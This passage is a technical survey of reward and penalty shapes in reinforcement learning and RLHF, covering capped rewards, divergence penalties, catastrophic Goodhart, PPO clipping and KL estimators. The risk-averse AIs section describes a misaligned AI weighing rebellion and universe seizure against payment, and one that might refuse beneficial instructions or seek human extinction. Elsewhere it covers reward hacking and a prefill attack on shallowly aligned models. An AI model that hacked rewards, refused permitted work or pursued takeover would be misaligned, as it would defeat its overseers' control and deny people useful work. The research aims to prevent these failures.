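Because the condition concerns the ratio of penalty to reward, designers can also meet it by capping the reward. This removes the system's reason to pursue an extreme success without removing its reason to avoid making a disaster worse, as capping the penalty would.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, cap the reward of a language model in this way. They replace the learned reward r with

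log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that is good enough and σ is the function that turned margins into probabilities in DPO. Under the usual model of preferences, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. The transformed reward is close to a straight line far below the reference and nearly flat above it.

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward can reliably distinguish two such answers, so the tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise. For two bad answers, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the transformed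 reward still changes the odds tenfold.

The cap matters most when training adds a reward for helpfulness to a reward for harmlessness. With raw rewards, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.45 for harmlessness gets the same total as an answer with 0.9 for both. After the transformation, the balanced answer is favored over the other by a factor of 1.8. If an answer's helpfulness matches the reference (a probability of 0.5), making it more helpful can't make up for more than a halving of the probability that it is harmless.

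In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced tricks that raised the learned reward, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional. But using a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. If the reference is too low, training stops improving answers too early, and if it is too high, the cap has no effect.

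In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue for bounding the reward both above and below, and use σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. They argue that very large rewards destabilise the policy by making it hard to train the critic, the part of the learning system that predicts future reward.

| r − r_ref | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.00005 | 0.00005 |
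| −5 | −5.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Gemma2-2B was trained with each reward, and another language model compared its answers with those of the starting model. After adjustment for length, the model won 0.1 per cent of comparisons when trained on the raw reward, 47.6 per cent with the log-sigmoid and 70.8 per cent with the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Bounding the reward did not always prevent it either. When rewards were clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean, the model won no comparisons, perhaps because the mean rises along with the hacked reward and raises the upper limit.

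These win rates measure the typical answer. Under the sigmoid, the difference between a bad answer at −5 and a terrible one at −10 is less than 0.01, while under the log-sigmoid it is about 5. The sigmoid handled reward hacking better, but training with it gives almost no extra reward for a bad answer over a terrible one. Fu and colleagues did not test how often rare, very harmful answers occurred.

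### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies a similar curve to a system's own wants. The research organisation proposes training AIs to value resources worth w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw),

with k = 0.01 as the running example. However large w becomes, u never reaches 1, while a loss of $500 already has a utility of about −147. The disutility of losses grows exponentially, so this curve also passes Armstrong and Brigo's test for an effective limit.

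Forethought aims to make rebellion unattractive to an AI whose goals have gone wrong. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe and otherwise ends with nothing. A risk-neutral AI would demand more than half the universe in return for cooperating. A risk-averse AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01x) for x dollars values the whole universe at no more than 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay, it will cooperate for $394, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is just above 0.5. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

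Because of the cap, the AI's choice depends only on the probabilities, not on the size of the prize. If the AI thinks that rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer will work. Forethought accepts this limit and expects the proposal to help with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help make stronger ones safe. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reader objected that the proposal would remove the warning that a failed early rebellion provides, since an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that revealed its misalignment in return for payment would provide the same warning without the damage.

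Another objection is that useful work involves risk, and an AI that manages a large company's money cannot refuse every gamble. Forethought answers that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources, and that employers already pay risk-averse hedge fund traders in ways that lead them to take risks with the fund's money.

The steep side of the curve causes more problems. An AI that cared only about human welfare and had this attitude to risk might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Forethought raises the possibility that it would even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent worse fates, and advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Paying the AI reduces the problem if it can use the money to soften a catastrophe. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of receiving and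 spending its payment in a catastrophe would still follow instructions that made the catastrophe ten times as likely. But if the original risk is tiny, an instruction might multiply it by a thousand, and the AI might then refuse.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) trained four language models towards this utility function. In one test question, a model with $70,000 in the bank chooses between a gamble with a 14 per cent chance of losing everything and an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000, and a gamble with a 22 per cent chance of losing everything and a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. The correct answer under the utility function is the first gamble, although its average payoff is about $665,000 lower. A loss of $70,000 has a disutility of roughly e^700, so only the probability of that loss matters.

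Four models were trained to behave as they would if prompted with a description of a risk-averse character. On the standard test questions, the two Gemma models came close to the behaviour the description produced when used as a prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the test format. The Gemma models had no such advantage. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still accept a favourable gamble, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

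All these gambles were hypothetical. The proposal depends on an AI making the same kind of choice when it has a real chance of taking over, and as Forethought acknowledges, nobody can safely train on that situation.

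## Penalties on how far a policy moves from its reference

A designer who cannot list every harmful outcome can still penalise a policy for behaving differently from a reference policy that people already trust. The penalty measures this difference with a divergence, a number that is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability and positive otherwise. Some divergences have a maximum and others do not, so a penalty can saturate even if the designer never caps it.

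### Four divergences

For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the general form of a large family of divergences:

D = E₀[f(r)],

where E₀ is the average under the reference and f is a convex function that is zero at r = 1. Four members of the family matter here.

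| Divergence | f(r) | In words | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of r − 1 | the share of probability that has moved | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [r log r − (1 + r) log((1 + r)/2)] | average KL divergence of the two policies from their midpoint | log 2, about 0.69 |
| KL | r log r | average log-ratio under the new policy | none |
| Chi-squared | (r − 1)² | average squared relative change under the reference | none |

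Total variation has a maximum even though its f grows without bound. The average of r under the reference is always 1, so r can reach a million only on actions whose combined reference probability is at most one in a million. If f grows no faster than r, as in total variation, this low probability offsets the large values of f. For KL and chi-squared, f grows faster than r, since f(r)/r is log r for KL and roughly r for chi-squared, so the low probability does not fully offset it.

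Suppose the reference takes some action one time in a million, and the new policy takes it with probability p and scales down its other probabilities in proportion.

| New probability p | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Total variation increases linearly with p and ends at 1. Jensen-Shannon starts at about a third of that slope and steepens a little. KL is also nearly linear but much steeper, and chi-squared increases quadratically and ends at a million.

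The divergences differ even more in how they treat rarity. If the reference took the action once in a trillion times instead of once in a million, raising its probability to 0.1 would leave the first two columns unchanged, but KL would go from 1.06 to 2.44 and chi-squared from ten thousand to ten billion. A bounded divergence thus measures how much behaviour has changed but barely depends on how rare the new behaviour was under the reference. If the reference never takes the action, KL and chi-squared are infinite for any p above zero, like a barrier.

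### Catastrophic Goodhart

KL divergence has no maximum, but it can be tiny even when the reward it should restrain is enormous. Kwa and colleagues proved this for a proxy reward, the measured reward that training maximises in place of what people want. They model the proxy as true utility plus an error. If the proxy has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. They called this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

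The proof picks a high reward t and raises the total probability of all rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those rewards is at least t, so together they add about c or more to the mean. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ),

and it goes to zero as t grows if the logarithm grows more slowly than t. A heavy tail guarantees exactly that.

For a Pareto reward with a tail index of 2, P(X > t) = 1/t² and the mean is 2. With c = 10, the mean rises by at least 10, and in fact by about 20, because rewards above t average 2t.

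| t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Rise in mean reward | KL (in nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0105 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 | 100 |

A KL penalty would need a weight of about 1,900 to cancel the gain at t = 10,000 and about 130,000 at t = 1,000,000, so no fixed weight is enough. With an exponential tail, which is light, the same shift has a KL of about 10 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) however large t is, and with a Gaussian tail the KL grows with t.

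The policy at t = 10,000 behaves like the reference in 999 answers out of 1,000. If true utility is light-tailed, average true utility can hardly change, so the rise of 20 is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models by taking all complete answers that score above t and multiplying their probabilities by the same factor.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. A training run would first have to sample by chance an answer that the reference gives once in 100 million times. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case true utility might grow too. They also show that the problem is not specific to KL. If a system picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently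 heavier tail than utility does, then raising the threshold eventually brings no gain in utility.

With light tails, a limit on KL also limits the average reward. If error and utility are also independent and utility has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility to any level. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is Gaussian when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet selecting for ever higher proxy reward brings average utility back to zero, because the highest scores come from outputs with middling utility and large positive errors.

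A bounded reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can be the wrong reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### What chi-squared guarantees

In the table above, chi-squared stays at 100 while KL vanishes. A short derivation shows when this protection is general. Let U be the proxy reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the reference. The gain in average reward is

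E₀[(r − 1)(U − μ)],

since r has an average of 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of r − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, so

gain ≤ σ · √(chi-squared).

If σ is 1 and chi-squared is 0.01, no policy can gain more than 0.1, whatever the rest of the reward's distribution is. A penalty of λ times chi-squared grows as the square of the largest possible gain, so it meets the previous section's growth condition, and the penalised gain is at most σ²/(4λ).

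The guarantee holds only if σ is finite, which for a power-law tail requires an index a above 2. Below 2, it can fail in the same way as KL. Moving probability c/t above t produces a chi-squared divergence of about c² · t^(a−2). With a = 3 and c = 10, the divergence is a million at t = 10,000. With a = 1.5 and the same c, it is 1 at t = 10,000 and 0.1 at t = 1,000,000, and it keeps shrinking as t grows, while the gain does not shrink.

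When the index is exactly 2, the shift in the table incurs a large penalty, but σ is infinite, so a policy that spreads its extra probability over the whole tail can gain any amount at a fixed chi-squared. With chi-squared fixed at 1, tilting towards rewards up to a million gains only about 5, and the gain grows very slowly, like the square root of the logarithm of that reward limit.

Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals log(1 + chi-squared). Higher orders put more weight on large ratios. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on the divergence of order α bounds the gain if the reward raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average. Order 3 requires this only for the power 1.5, so it would cover a reward with a tail index of 1.8, for which chi-squared gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for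 some positive θ, up to scale. This includes many heavy tails but no power laws.

They also describe the best policy under each limit. Under KL, it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(U/β), where U is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty. Under chi-squared, it multiplies that probability by U minus a threshold and gives answers below the threshold zero probability. If one answer has a reward of 10 and another 20, the KL policy with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 22,000, while the chi-squared policy with a threshold of 0 only doubles them.

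### Evidence on the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards that real reward models assign have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had written. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian, except for Starling's rewards on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

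Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1 per cent of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem, by contrast, describes a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence.

These tests, published in 2024, support light tails for two reward models, both small by current standards, but they do not reach far into the tail. The shift at t = 10,000 depends on rewards with a reference probability of one in 100 million, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including one. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think that error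 and utility are probably not independent, which would explain why optimising a reward model too hard makes answers worse even when its tails are light.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that common open reward models still look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the proxy reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the power 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward and used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for true quality. Under a KL penalty, the proxy kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. All runs used the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so part of the benefit may come from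 a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

In a second experiment, they trained a Qwen model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with token strings that need not mean anything. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a Gaussian's, and an independent score of the decoded text eventually fell. Order 4 reduced both effects. This does not establish that the rewards were heavy-tailed, since an exponential tail is also heavier than a Gaussian's but does not count as heavy. The rewards also came from a policy in training, whereas the theorem concerns rewards under the reference. But the experiment shows that a search can reach scores that ordinary sampling would miss.

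### KL and chi-squared in five environments

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption, that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy. Scale both to a standard deviation of 1 and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ², and the inequality above limits how much a policy can gain from the remainder. Hence

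true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared)].

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a policy that raises the proxy reward by 1 must raise the true reward by at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.6 does not guarantee any increase in the true reward. If the square-root term is subtracted from the proxy reward, a policy can score higher than the reference only if its true reward is also higher.

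The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, not just which actions they choose in a given state. Comparing only the actions can give a very different result. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy that rewards spending less on insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions but drives patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

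Laidlaw and colleagues compared the options in five environments. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed, and a policy can raise it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway move freely. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political downsides of decisions. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. For language models, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher values are better.

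| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visited states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on visited states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
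| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Any penalty was far better than none. Applying the penalty to both states and actions, rather than actions alone, helped in all four environments where the two differ. (They are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt.) The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. When the penalty covered both states and actions, chi-squared was better in all four, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. On states alone, KL was better in the pandemic and traffic simulations, although its traffic runs varied widely (median −1.34, standard deviation 22.6). On actions alone, KL was slightly better in three of the five environments.

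Picking the best weight for each method requires knowing the true reward, which designers don't know in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared worked well over a wider range of weights, which may be its more useful advantage.

A KL penalty on a whole answer also does not determine where in the answer the policy changes. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses training that combines a KL penalty with a harm score between 0 and 1 for the complete text. If the first few tokens settle the score, for instance by deciding whether the model refuses, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, and the KL term keeps them at the reference. The model learns to refuse at the start, but an attacker who supplies the opening words of a harmful answer gets the reference model's continuation. This is another drawback of a flat penalty. If the score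 depended on how harmful the answer became, later tokens would still affect it, and training would encourage the model to stop partway. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover, which produces a gradient at every position.

### PPO clipping

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, limits policy shifts in another way. Here r compares the current policy with the slightly older version that generated the training data, not with the trusted reference. Let A be the advantage, how much better the answer scored than expected. For each token, PPO maximises

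the smaller of r · A and clip(r) · A,

where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With a positive advantage, this equals

r · A − A · max(r − 1 − ε, 0).

The second term is a penalty that starts at r = 1 + ε and then grows as fast as the gain. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the objective is 1.2 at r = 1.2, at r = 3 and at r = 100. Beyond the threshold the gradient is zero, so the objective neither raises this token's probability further nor brings it back down. For a negative advantage, the objective is likewise flat below r = 1 − ε.

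The ratio can still leave the range because all tokens share the same network, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. The limit also moves with the policy, so fifty rounds that each raise a probability by the permitted 20 per cent multiply it by about 9,100.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Truly PPO* (2020) for showing that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence. It also cites Engstrom and colleagues (2020) for showing that implementation details matter more than the clipping itself. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) likewise states that clipping the ratio does not explicitly limit how far the policy shifts, and describes the alternative in *Truly PPO*, which clips according to KL instead. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) states that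 PPO cannot keep even the ratio within the clipping range, and suggests adding a KL term to do so.

Zeng and Zhang (2018) tested a barrier in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*. It beat PPO on 34 of 49 Atari games by final reward and on 27 by average reward over training. But the barrier was loose, because it limited the squared difference between the square roots of an action's old and new probabilities to 0.5, which lets a probability rise from 0.01 to 0.65 in one round. The better scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a tight limit helps.

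Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO limits the wrong quantity. Total variation is half the average of the absolute value of r − 1, and PPO in effect estimates that average from a single token. PPO clips a token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, because r is 100, although only about 1 per cent of the probability has moved. It doesn't clip a token that goes from 0.99 to 0.80, because r is 0.81, although 19 per cent has moved. Their method, DPPO, instead uses the absolute change in probability to decide when to set the gradient to zero.

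To find out which updates make training collapse, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent. Training collapsed without any limit. It became stable when they blocked only updates where the answer had scored badly and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were never more than 0.5 per cent of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse. The failure therefore came from a tiny share of updates with very large shifts, and a rule with zero gradient beyond its threshold was enough to contain them once it measured the right quantity, the fall in the token's probability.

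Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, object that DPPO, like PPO, gives no corrective signal beyond its threshold. They compare both with SPO and their own method, DRPO, which use quadratic penalties. SPO penalises (r − 1)², which amounts to a chi-squared penalty weighted by the size of the advantage. DRPO penalises the squared change in probability. Each method multiplies a token's ordinary gradient by a weight, and a negative weight pulls the policy back. The table applies the methods to Qi and colleagues' two tokens, with a limit of 0.2 on the ratio and 0.15 on the change in probability.

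| Method | Weight, token going from 0.0001 to 0.01 | Weight, token going from 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 1 |
| SPO | −494 | 0.04 |
| DPPO | 1 | 0 |
| DRPO | 0.93 | −0.27 |

SPO's weight has no limit, while DRPO's always lies between −5.7 and 7.7 at this setting. Yao and colleagues report that DRPO made training more stable and efficient across several model sizes and architectures. DRPO's penalty is bounded because no probability can change by more than 1, but unlike a capped penalty, it keeps growing until the policy has moved as far as it can.

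These experiments mostly measured progress on mathematics, where rare tokens are often useful exploration and a weight of −494 is a nuisance. In safety training, a rare token might be the first word of an answer to a dangerous request. A model that gives such answers in 1 per cent of cases instead of 0.01 per cent is a hundred times as dangerous in that respect, and both DPPO and DRPO would do almost nothing to prevent the change.

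### Estimating KL from samples

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that many other regularisers have appeared in the literature and vanished by the next generation of models, while KL has stayed. But nobody can compute KL exactly over all possible answers, so training programs estimate it from the tokens that the model happens to produce. With r now the ratio of the current policy to the trusted reference again, the usual estimators are

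K1 = log r, K2 = ½ (log r)², and K3 = 1/r − 1 + log r.

K1 and K3 are both correct on average, and K3 usually varies less. But training depends on the gradient, which differs depending on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for K1 and K3, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with each combination.

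| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | that of KL | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | that of forward KL, token by token | stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, none of the KL penalty the designer intended. K3 in the reward is worse because it can push the policy further from the reference. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference to 0.0001. K3 is then about 992, so whenever the model produces the token, the penalty is large and training lowers the token's probability further. K1 in the reward would be −6.9, and this negative penalty would raise the token's probability back towards the reference.

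GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, made K3 in the loss popular. Forward KL swaps the two policies and averages the log-ratio under the reference, which changes how training treats actions that were rare. The table gives the factor that multiplies a sampled token's gradient in each penalty. Only differences in this factor between tokens matter, since a factor that is the same for all tokens averages out.

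| Ratio r to the reference | K3 in the loss | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 13.8 | 2,000,000 |

K3's factor levels off at 1, so training treats a token that has become ten times as likely almost the same as one that has become a million times as likely. In the earlier example, where an action rises from one in a million to 0.1, KL is 1.06 but forward KL is only 0.105, and forward KL would still be 0.105 if the action had started at one in a trillion. A common implementation of an unbounded penalty therefore behaves like a saturating one when the policy makes rare actions more likely. Forward KL does grow without limit in the opposite case, as the policy stops doing something the reference often does.

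Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss, though they did not test rare harms. With a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's was 16 per cent higher on mathematics and 4 per cent higher on the sciences. When training used answers from older versions of the model, none of the combinations had the right gradient, but the same two remained stable, while training without any penalty became unstable.

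*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 has the wrong average but gives the right gradient when placed in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms this and adds that the gradient becomes biased when the data come from an older policy. It combines K3's value with K2's gradient. For diffusion language models, which refine a whole text instead of writing it token by token, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and sudden gradient spikes with K3 in the loss, and smooth training with K2. K3's 1/r term makes such spikes possible because it becomes very large when the model produces something it now considers far less likely than the reference does.

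All these estimators rely on samples, so they can miss a rare shift. The catastrophic Goodhart policy at t = 10,000 differs from its reference in one answer per thousand. A batch of 256 answers has a 23 per cent chance of containing such an answer, and without one, K1 averages about −0.001, almost the same as if the policy had not moved. Those batches also contain none of the enormous rewards, so they do not encourage the shift. A batch that does contain such an answer includes both its log-ratio of 11.5 and its reward of at least 10,000. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one. This helps if the unusual answer starts the same way as an answer in the batch, but the estimate still misses changes that follow unsampled openings.

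## Reasons to keep a penalty finite

A penalty that levels off does no damage when the system can reliably avoid failure and never has a reason to go where the penalty is flat. If the system can't reliably avoid failure and the worst failures are severe enough, an unbounded penalty has an infinite average for every policy, so training can't use it to rank them.

### A single penalty for failure

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study one of the simplest possible penalties, a fixed deduction p when the system enters a failure state and the episode ends. In one example, a robot drives along a shelf and breaks if it falls to the ground. They ask how large p must be for the best policy to be safe.

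Some states are not failures yet but lead to failure whatever the system does, such as being in mid-air beside the shelf. The states from which the system can avoid failure forever form the viability kernel. A system that leaves the kernel will fail within some number of steps T, and if the reward per step is bounded, the reward it can collect before then is limited. Each step of delay multiplies rewards and penalties by a discount factor γ, but a failure penalty of p still subtracts at least γ^T · p. If p is finite but large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying, so every optimal policy stays inside.

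For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their formula shows that any penalty above

[(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γ^T

is sufficient. The terms in brackets cover the most that the system could gain by leaving, and dividing by γ^T makes up for the delay before the penalty.

| Steps from the point of no return to failure | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.9 | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
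| 50 | 2,150 | 68 |
| 100 | 418,000 | 177 |

A short-sighted system needs a very large penalty if failure comes long after the mistake that caused it. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event in the chain, which means penalising the robot for leaving the shelf rather than for hitting the ground. Looking further ahead usually lowers the required penalty too, but it can raise it if the safe states have negative rewards, because the system then has more to gain by escaping them.

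The threshold also depends on how well the reward describes the task. In a simplified satellite problem, where the satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when only the target orbit earned a reward. When the satellite earned a reward for being near the right height at any speed, the threshold was 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to a crash. With a reward that penalised speed and thrust, the threshold was 136.

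Penalties above the threshold do not change the best behaviour inside the kernel, because a policy that never fails never incurs them. An engineer who doesn't know the threshold can therefore choose a high penalty. But in practice, very large penalties can hinder exploration and make the calculations unstable, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

This penalty is an indicator, the flattest of the common shapes, so it is the same size for every violation. That does no harm while the system stays in the kernel, where it can still avoid a violation. But if a robot arm can no longer avoid hitting someone, discounting gives it a reason to delay the impact and no reason to reduce the force.

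### Exact penalties

Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. Lee's exercise illustrates this by minimising x²/2 while requiring x to equal 1. A quadratic penalty always leaves x short of 1, but the penalty ρ|x − 1| gives x = 1 exactly for any weight ρ above 1. Just below 1, the slope of the penalised objective is x − ρ, which is negative, so the optimiser moves x up. Just above 1, the slope is x + ρ, which is positive, so the optimiser moves x back down.

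The slope at the limit matters here, not the growth far away. The quadratic penalty grows without bound but has zero slope at the limit, so it barely penalises small violations. A capped version, ρ times the smaller of |x − 1| and K, is bounded but can still be exact. With ρ = 2, the best alternative to x = 1 is x = 0, where the penalised objective is 2K, compared with 0.5 at x = 1. The cap is therefore harmless if K is above 0.25. If K is lower, the minimum moves to x = 0, and the requirement has no effect on the solution.

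*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier theorem as showing that the discounted risk of failure is an exact penalty. *CSPO* instead gets exactness by adding a quadratic term to an adjustable linear one. The quadratic term acts only while the policy violates the limit, and it is weaker where the cost changes steeply, to avoid overshooting. The combined problem keeps the solutions of the original constrained problem, in the sense that the solutions of both satisfy the same first-order optimality conditions.

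### Worlds with unavoidable risk

The theorem assumes a deterministic world in which complete safety is possible. In a random world, a system with a penalty of 1,000 will accept a 1 per cent chance of failure for any gain above 10. Raising the penalty to a million reduces the chance it will accept for the same gain to one in 100,000, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

Massiani and colleagues expect their 2021 result to carry over to systems with disturbances if the system can stay safe whatever the disturbance. If it can't, they recommend limiting the probability of failure instead, and they show that a penalty is poorly suited to enforcing such a limit. In their example, one action earns a reward but leads to failure, and the limit allows the system to take it 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the action, and above 10 it never does. At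 10, every frequency scores the same, so no penalty makes 10 per cent the uniquely best frequency.

The proof also assumes a bound on the time to failure, which some systems don't have. A pencil takes longer to fall the closer it starts to vertical, and in a smooth model of its motion that time has no upper limit. The proof also treats the value of each state separately. A neural network estimates all the values together, so a huge penalty on failures can distort its estimates for nearby safe states. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a network estimates the values is an open question.

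Randomness can also come from the policy. Many learning methods add a bonus for unpredictable actions, weighted by a temperature α. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's long-term value. Every action keeps some probability, so no finite penalty makes the policy perfectly safe. But at a temperature of 1, lowering an action's value by 14 divides its odds by more than a million. The 2025 paper proves that a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen level, and that the most likely action is always safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. Any fixed penalty becomes too small if the temperature rises far enough, so the penalty has to increase with the temperature.

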